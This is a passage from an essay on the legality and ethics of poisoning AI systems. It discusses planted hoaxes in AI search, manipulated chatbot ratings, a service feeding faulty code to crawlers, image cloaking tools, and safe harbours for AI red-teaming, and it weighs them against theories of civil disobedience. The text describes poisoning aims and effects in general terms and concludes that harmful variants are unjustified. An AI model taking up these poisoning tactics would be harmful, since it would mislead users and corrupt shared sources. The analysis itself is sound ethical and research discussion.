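This is a temporary order from one regional court, in a case where Google's system had confused two companies rather than repeating a planted lie. If an overview accurately summarised the crocodile page, Google would have a better argument that it was only passing on someone else's claim. But the court's reasoning still seems to apply, because the reader would still see a complete statement about the mayor.

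### Terms of service and bans

An activist who publishes the story on a personal website usually has no contract with the AI company to breach and no account for it to close. The company can still block the website from its crawler or search index, which is probably the more useful remedy.

Someone who poisons a chatbot's ratings has an account with the company that runs it. AI companies' terms generally forbid users to disrupt the service or get around its safeguards, so the company could ban the user or sue for breach of contract. A lawsuit would be difficult because the company would have to show what a few dishonest ratings cost it. Banning the user is easy, but the user can easily open another account.

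The activist agreed to Reddit's rules by using the site. The rule against misleading AI-generated content would not cover a crocodile story written by hand. Reddit also bans deceptive impersonation but allows satire and parody, so a forged statement from the mayor might break that rule, depending on how obvious the joke was. Using several accounts to vote for the story would count as content manipulation, which Reddit prohibits whatever the story says.

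Reddit's volunteer moderators can also remove posts and ban people from their own communities. This works when the moderators object to the content, as those of r/biohackers did to peptide marketing, but Reddit's staff would have to intervene in a community like r/poisonAI, whose purpose is to post false stories. Wikipedia is stricter, because it forbids deliberate hoaxes even as experiments, and its administrators can block editors who post them.

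### Protection for independent testers

Account bans are a bigger threat to researchers, who may need months of access to measure a chatbot's behaviour. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that terms written to stop misuse also discourage honest testing. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies for protection from suspension.

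A follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems and a way to share them with every company affected. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, published a voluntary safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over such research and to relax terms that would forbid it.

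Safe harbors for good-faith research would not protect most activists who plant material on the live web. A company can give up only its own right to sue or ban somebody. It cannot stop the mayor from suing or Reddit from deleting the post. HackerOne's version covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Good faith also requires avoiding harm to other people and reporting the flaw, and an activist who wants the false answer to stay up until reporters see it has a reason not to report it.

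Germain's hot-dog article has a better claim to protection, because the championship was imaginary and the real reporters named in it had agreed to appear. To have a similar claim, an activist would need to invent the mayor as well as the crocodile, get permission from the website hosting the story, and tell the AI company promptly when its system repeated the story.

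## Whether poisoning can be justified as civil disobedience

Some defenders of data poisoning think it belongs in the tradition of what philosophers call civil disobedience, which includes the sit-ins by civil rights protesters at whites-only lunch counters in the American South. Most people now believe those protesters were in the right, even though they broke the law. Whether an act is legal doesn't settle whether it is right, so an activist who plants false text can do something wrong without breaking any law or owing anybody damages.

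### The argument from injustice

Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University in Australia made this case in April 2026, in an article for The Conversation that Stuff reprinted. They compare poisoning with Rosa Parks's protest on a segregated bus in Alabama, and with hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. Their argument comes to this:

1. AI companies, with the approval of governments, are causing serious injustice.
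2. Lawful ways of opposing it are inadequate.
3. Poisoning is a proportionate way to resist.
4. Therefore poisoning can be justified, even if it is illegal.

Tanner and colleagues focus mostly on the first premise. Their list of wrongs includes child abuse, election interference, mass unemployment, and violations of privacy and copyright. Some are plainly injustices. Others, such as losing a job to a machine, are serious harms that many people would not call unjust if society compensated the workers.

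The target must also be connected to the injustice. The rabies hoax on r/poisonAI most visibly embarrassed DuckDuckGo. An artist whose pictures DuckDuckGo never copied would have a poor reason for attacking its search tool.

The second premise needs evidence that Tanner and colleagues do not provide. They mention boycotts, strikes and lawsuits, but do not show that these have failed. The record of lawful protest is mixed. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems, notes that Google decided in 2018 not to renew a military AI contract that its employees had opposed. It also describes a later contract that bars the companies involved from halting services because of a boycott. Thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and it started a worldwide debate, but no pause followed. Lawful protest therefore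 seems to work sometimes, and an activist should at least have tried it on the particular grievance before poisoning a system.

The third premise is the weakest. Tanner and colleagues write that 250 documents could compromise models of any size, which greatly overstates what the backdoor experiment found. They also admit that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is supposed to resist. In their sugar bowl example, too, the person who drinks the salty coffee is a guest, not the hotel's owner.

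### Rawls's conditions

Tanner and colleagues quote the American philosopher John Rawls, who described civil disobedience as one of the "stabilising devices" of a constitutional system. But he meant something much narrower than most data poisoning. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political act against the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The protesters give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which helps convince other citizens that they are sincere.

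Publishing the crocodile story on a personal website is probably not a crime, in which case it does not meet this definition. It may still be wrong, but defending it would not require a justification for breaking the law.

The demand for openness is harder to meet. Members of r/poisonAI post publicly, but under pseudonyms and in character. Poison Fountain's organisers announced their aim anonymously, and their service does not label its faulty code as faulty. If they gave notice of each poisoned page, AI companies could filter it out.

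The authorities would also stop some other protests if they were announced in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the example of anti-nuclear activists who plan to trespass on a military base. Some philosophers therefore require only that protesters take responsibility afterwards. Thomas Germain, who published the hot-dog ranking under his own name, easily meets that standard.

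Planting a page may count as violence in Rawls's sense, even though it involves no physical force. He excluded violence because an act likely to injure people is not a way of appealing to them, and false advice about a medicine could injure someone badly. Whether poisoners accept the legal consequences is hard to assess when nobody is known to have been prosecuted, though those who act anonymously have tried to avoid them.

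A protest that fits the definition still needs a justification. Rawls sets three conditions:

- The injustice is substantial and clear, preferably a violation of basic liberties or equal opportunity.
- Ordinary political appeals have failed.
- The protesters show restraint if many groups with equally good claims would cause serious disorder by all protesting in this way.

Rawls thought that people should usually leave economic complaints to ordinary politics, because reasonable citizens disagree about the facts. His view would probably rule out civil disobedience over unemployment caused by AI, but perhaps not over interference with elections. Critics find this restriction arbitrary. Many also accept civil disobedience against banks, health insurers and other private bodies, which is relevant because most targets of data poisoning are companies.

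The third condition, restraint, seems more important for poisoning than for a sit-in. One group's absurd hoax is a joke, but if every group with an equally good grievance planted false pages, searches on obscure subjects would become useless. Rawls suggested that groups should coordinate their protests, but that seems unlikely among the anonymous users of a dozen Reddit communities.

Poison Fountain's organisers want to damage AI models whether or not the public agrees, so they are not mainly appealing to anyone's sense of justice. Rawls would call this militant action, which he thought was sometimes justified, though he did not try to explain when.

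### The first writers on hacktivism

Early work on hacktivism mostly followed Rawls's approach. In *Terrorism and Civil Disobedience*, Manion and Goodrum defend virtual sit-ins, in which many people overload a website at once, but worry that hacktivism could turn into breaking into computers "for kicks or cash". According to Delmas's *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?* (2018), they require an ethical motive, no damage to people or property, and a willingness to take responsibility for the outcome.

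Himma's *Hacking as Politically Motivated Civil Disobedience* examines the argument that harmless break-ins are justified because they teach people about security. The person who tampered with Amazon Q gave a similar reason. Delmas reports that Himma's own conditions for justified hacktivism are that hacktivists act openly, take responsibility, harm no innocent third parties and have a plausible, well-supported political cause.

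Poison Fountain fails at least two of these standards, since its organisers are anonymous and want to cause damage. The rabies hoax does better on harm but still fails on responsibility.

### Protest that isn't civil

Candice Delmas, a philosopher at Northeastern University, thinks such tests are unfair to hacktivists. Rawls's theory is about a nearly just society, and Delmas argues that the internet is very different because companies decide who can speak and who will hear them. A demonstrator can stand outside a shop with a placard, but a company's website has no public space next to it, and few people would notice a protest on a personal blog.

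This is less true of AI search. If a false page about an obscure subject can get into an AI answer, so can an accurate page about the company's conduct. An activist who complains about copyright or jobs therefore needs a reason to plant a lie instead of publishing the complaint. Germain had one, because getting a chatbot to repeat a true story would not have shown that it would repeat nonsense.

In a chapter of *Protest and Dissent*, edited by Schwartzberg, Delmas proposes admitting that covert or offensive protests are uncivil and then asking whether they can be justified anyway, rather than stretching the term "civil disobedience" to cover hacktivism. The suffragettes, for example, cut telegraph wires and smashed shop windows. Even Martin Luther King's willingness to go to jail, which Rawls's followers take as a sign of respect for the legal system, was largely a tactic.

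Oxford University Press, in its summary of Delmas's book *A Duty to Resist*, lists sabotage and denial-of-service attacks among the acts that can be justified. But acting on principle is not enough by itself. In the 2018 paper, Delmas sorts hacktivism into five types and sketches separate conditions for them. Delmas does not discuss data poisoning, but three of the types correspond fairly well to its aims:

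| Aim of the poisoning | Closest type in Delmas | When it can be justified |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing a bias or fault | Whistleblowing | It reveals serious wrongdoing or something the public ought to know, the person limits the harm, and lawful routes come first |
| Embarrassing an institution | Guerrilla communication | If it is harmless, its political or artistic value only has to outweigh minor costs |
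| Damaging the technology | Vigilantism | It endangers nobody, the target is doing wrong, and the authorities are unlikely to act |

Delmas wrote the whistleblowing conditions for people who leak government secrets. A leaker reveals a document that already existed, but someone who plants a page and then publicises the AI system's answer has created part of the evidence. An audit can usually expose a bias without this problem. Planting false text is therefore easiest to justify when the aim is to show that strangers can manipulate the system and a private test would not be enough.

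Poisoning meant to embarrass its target has to meet a much lower standard. Delmas gives the example of a fake Lufthansa website that advertised a "Deportation Class", with no return flights, to protest against the airline's part in deportations. The rabies story is similar satire, and it can have some value without proving anything about bias.

Damage is the hardest aim to justify. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, the hacktivist group Anonymous published the home address of a man it had wrongly identified as the officer. Delmas thinks this would have been unjustified even if Anonymous had identified the right man, because it risked mob violence. Delmas is more sympathetic to the group's attacks on companies that had blocked donations to WikiLeaks, partly because those attacks destroyed no data. Poison Fountain's organisers can't use that defence, because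 their method is to corrupt data.

### Hiding from a system and misleading it

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's book *Obfuscation* (2015) offers another defence of false data. They define obfuscation as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. One example is TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends random queries to a search engine so that the company running it cannot easily tell which queries reflect the user's interests. Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that obfuscation can be a fair response when people have little power to refuse collection and cannot see what a company does with their data.

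An artist who uses Glaze has a similar defence, because Glaze alters the artist's own pictures to protect them from imitation. The defence is weaker for a story about a rabid president, because the story doesn't protect anyone's privacy.

The word "attack" can make even defensive acts sound criminal. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) points out that a facial recognition system cannot tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber. Security researchers would call a photographer an attacker for altering pictures of a demonstration so that software cannot detect the faces. Defences against such attacks can therefore help a government suppress dissent.

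Albert and colleagues describe an imagined arms race in which protesters move from masks to patterned clothing and then to special glasses. The government improves its software each time and finally identifies people by their irises or the way they walk, which leaves the protesters under closer surveillance than before.

This is a good argument against treating every attacker as a villain, but it is a weaker defense of data poisoning, because its examples all involve people who avoid a system or find out what it contains. None of them involves changing the answers that other people receive.

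Poisoning could also lead to an arms race between hoaxers and AI companies. If the companies respond to hoaxes by trusting only large publishers, they will harm some honest people more than the hoaxers. For example, someone with an accurate complaint about a landlord, and nowhere except Reddit to publish it, will lose a way of being heard.

### People who rely on the answers

The most serious objection to poisoning is that it can hurt innocent people. A defender could reply that many legitimate protests do too. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a lawful strike by ambulance workers may have worse consequences than minor vandalism.

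An important difference from a strike, however, is that poisoning gives the people it affects no warning. When a train driver goes on strike, passengers know that the train is not coming and can take a bus, but someone who gets a poisoned answer may act on it. An outage caused by Anonymous Sudan was less deceptive than a subtly wrong answer, because ChatGPT's users could see that it was not working.

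The company and the hacktivist can both be responsible for the harm a poisoned answer causes. A defender of the poisoning could also blame the company for offering an unreliable product, and that is partly right, since the company chose to put the answer in front of the public and probably earned money from it. But the company's share of the blame doesn't excuse the hacktivist, just as a shop's carelessness in leaving its medicine cabinet unlocked doesn't excuse a person who switches the labels.

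Poisoning is also harder to justify because it may deceive people as well as crawlers. Fooling a crawler is not obviously wrong, since a crawler has no beliefs and its owner often collected the page without asking. But *Data Leverage* (2020), a study of how the public can use its data to put pressure on technology companies, recognises that poisoning generally has to affect a platform's other users to hurt the company, and the planted text may deceive those users too. Hardly anyone would condemn the abolitionists Delmas mentions, who deceived slave patrols, but their targets were the people committing the injustice rather than bystanders.

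Hacktivists have a better answer to complaints about anonymity. Aaron Swartz, who downloaded millions of academic articles in a protest against paywalls, faced up to 35 years in prison. It is unreasonable to expect protesters to accept a punishment far out of proportion to what they did. Gyevnár and colleagues also used pseudonyms in their experiment with false datasets, so that the AI agents would not trust the data more because they recognised the researchers' names.

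Anonymity makes it hard for the public to distinguish a protester from a peptide seller or a propagandist. A group can reduce this problem by explaining afterwards what it planted and why, without naming its members. It should also say where the false pages are so that others can remove them.

### Shared sources and unpaid work

Planted text can also spoil sources that people use for other purposes. Common Crawl serves university researchers as well as large AI companies, and Wikipedia's readers include people who never use a chatbot. Brunton and Nissenbaum answer the charge that obfuscation pollutes data by arguing that clean data is not always worth more than what the obfuscator is trying to protect. This argument works well when the data is an advertising company's secret profiles of its users, but badly when it is an encyclopedia.

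Volunteers often have to clean up after poisoning, as they did after the University of Minnesota's experiment on Linux. Poisoning is therefore an inconsistent way to protest what activists might call AI companies' exploitation of moderators' unpaid judgement, because it gives those moderators more unpaid work.

Whether poisoning can be justified depends largely on where the activist posts. Members of r/poisonAI mostly keep their stories in a community that exists for that purpose, with the moderators' agreement. Somebody who posts the same stories in a support group for rabies patients' families makes strangers do the work of removing them. So does somebody who makes a false edit to Wikipedia, even if an editor reverts it within minutes.

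### Does it have to work?

Delmas (2021), in *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society*, responds to the common objection that uncivil protest alienates the public. Delmas argues that the evidence for this mostly concerns violence, and that covert protest is different. People did not know the name of the anonymous source in the Watergate scandal, so they did not turn against the source. Delmas adds that activists may not be trying to persuade the public. Those who attack whaling ships want to save whales, and they succeed if the whales survive.

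That is a fair reply to critics who assume every protest must win people over. But it also means that activists who want to damage AI have to show that they can. *Data Leverage* describes poisoning as a contest with a company's data scientists, who may find a defence at any time. If they detect and delete the poisoned data, the protest turns into a data strike, in which people withhold their data. In that case, Poison Fountain's supporters could have achieved much the same by blocking crawlers, without making faulty code.

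In *AI poisoning*, a Polish article responding to Tanner and colleagues, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that such methods count as resistance at all. Google's AI Overviews once described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese, but this did not help artists whose work AI companies had used. Wilkowski argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless in at least the most critical applications. Wrong answers in those applications would also do people the most harm.

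A rough calculation shows why this is a problem. Let *p* be the chance that the planted material really changes a system, *B* the benefit if it does and *H* the harm to users if it does. Let *C* be the cost that arises either way, such as volunteers' time. If only the consequences matter, the protest is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > *p* × *H* + *C*, which is the same as *B* − *H* > *C* ÷ *p*

A small chance of success, *p*, reduces the likelihood of harm to users and of any benefit by the same proportion, but the burden of cleaning up, *C*, remains whether or not the poisoning succeeds. If *p* is one in a thousand, the benefit has to exceed the harm by more than a thousand times *C*.

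Poison Fountain's organisers could reply that *B* is enormous because machine intelligence threatens the human species. If they are right about the threat, even a tiny chance of averting it could outweigh a lot of wasted time. But they need to show that worse training data would reduce the threat. Worse data might slow AI companies down, or it might lead them to release models with more hidden faults, and nobody has measured either effect.

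This reasoning is also dangerous, because anyone convinced enough that a catastrophe is coming can use it to excuse almost anything. Rawls's demand that protesters appeal to principles most citizens share was partly meant to prevent this. Some people would reject the calculation even if it favoured the activists, because they think it is wrong to use unsuspecting strangers this way.

### Four acts

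| Act | Who may be misled | Could they tell? | Worst likely harm | Can it be justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An artist cloaks their own pictures | People who train a model on the pictures | Sometimes, with the right software | A model that imitates the artist badly | Yes |
| Activists publish an absurd hoax | Some users of AI search | Usually | Brief confusion or alarm | Often |
| A hidden service feeds faulty code to crawlers | Developers, and programmers who use their models | Rarely | Broken or insecure software | Not on present evidence |
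| Someone plants false medical advice | People who are ill | Rarely | Injury or death | No |

Poisoning is easiest to justify when artists alter their own pictures, because the company had no permission to use them and human viewers see almost no difference. Nightshade is somewhat harder to justify than Glaze because it is meant to make the model give other people the wrong image, such as a dog when they ask for a cat, though this will do few of them much harm. If the artists had sold the pictures to the company for training and then secretly altered them, that would be fraud.

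However, owning the data does not settle whether poisoning it is justified. *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (Schöttner, 2026) considers patients who alter their own medical data to keep it from large technology companies. It quotes Adomaitis and Oak, who point out that such attacks are often responses to earlier misuse. But it also cites a success rate of 65% to 85% for attacks on medical imaging systems using 200 to 400 poisoned images. A patient who resents a company's use of a scan has a real grievance, but that does not justify causing someone else to be misdiagnosed.

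An absurd hoax is justifiable mainly because readers can recognise it. The rabies story became harder to recognise, and so harder to justify, when WKNA49 rewrote it as news, and the activists who wrote it should have been ready to correct it. A story that the mayor's crocodile votes at council meetings is fairly harmless. If the same activists published a false notice that a polling station had moved, people could lose their votes, and the activists could not defend it as satire. The notice would be unjustified even if it exposed a serious weakness in AI search.

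The hidden feed of faulty code would be easier to defend if its organisers published a list of the planted errors after a fixed period and if they could keep the code away from small developers and universities. Both changes would probably make it less effective. Evidence that the feed had slowed a dangerous project after lawful opposition failed would strengthen the defence more, but the organisers have not produced any.

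No similar change would justify posting false medical advice on the live web. A sick person who follows the advice can be harmed however good the poster's motive, and a correction may arrive too late. A researcher can instead test a false dosage on an AI system in private. Gyevnár and colleagues wrote that keeping poisoned data off the public internet was the only ethical way to run a realistic test.
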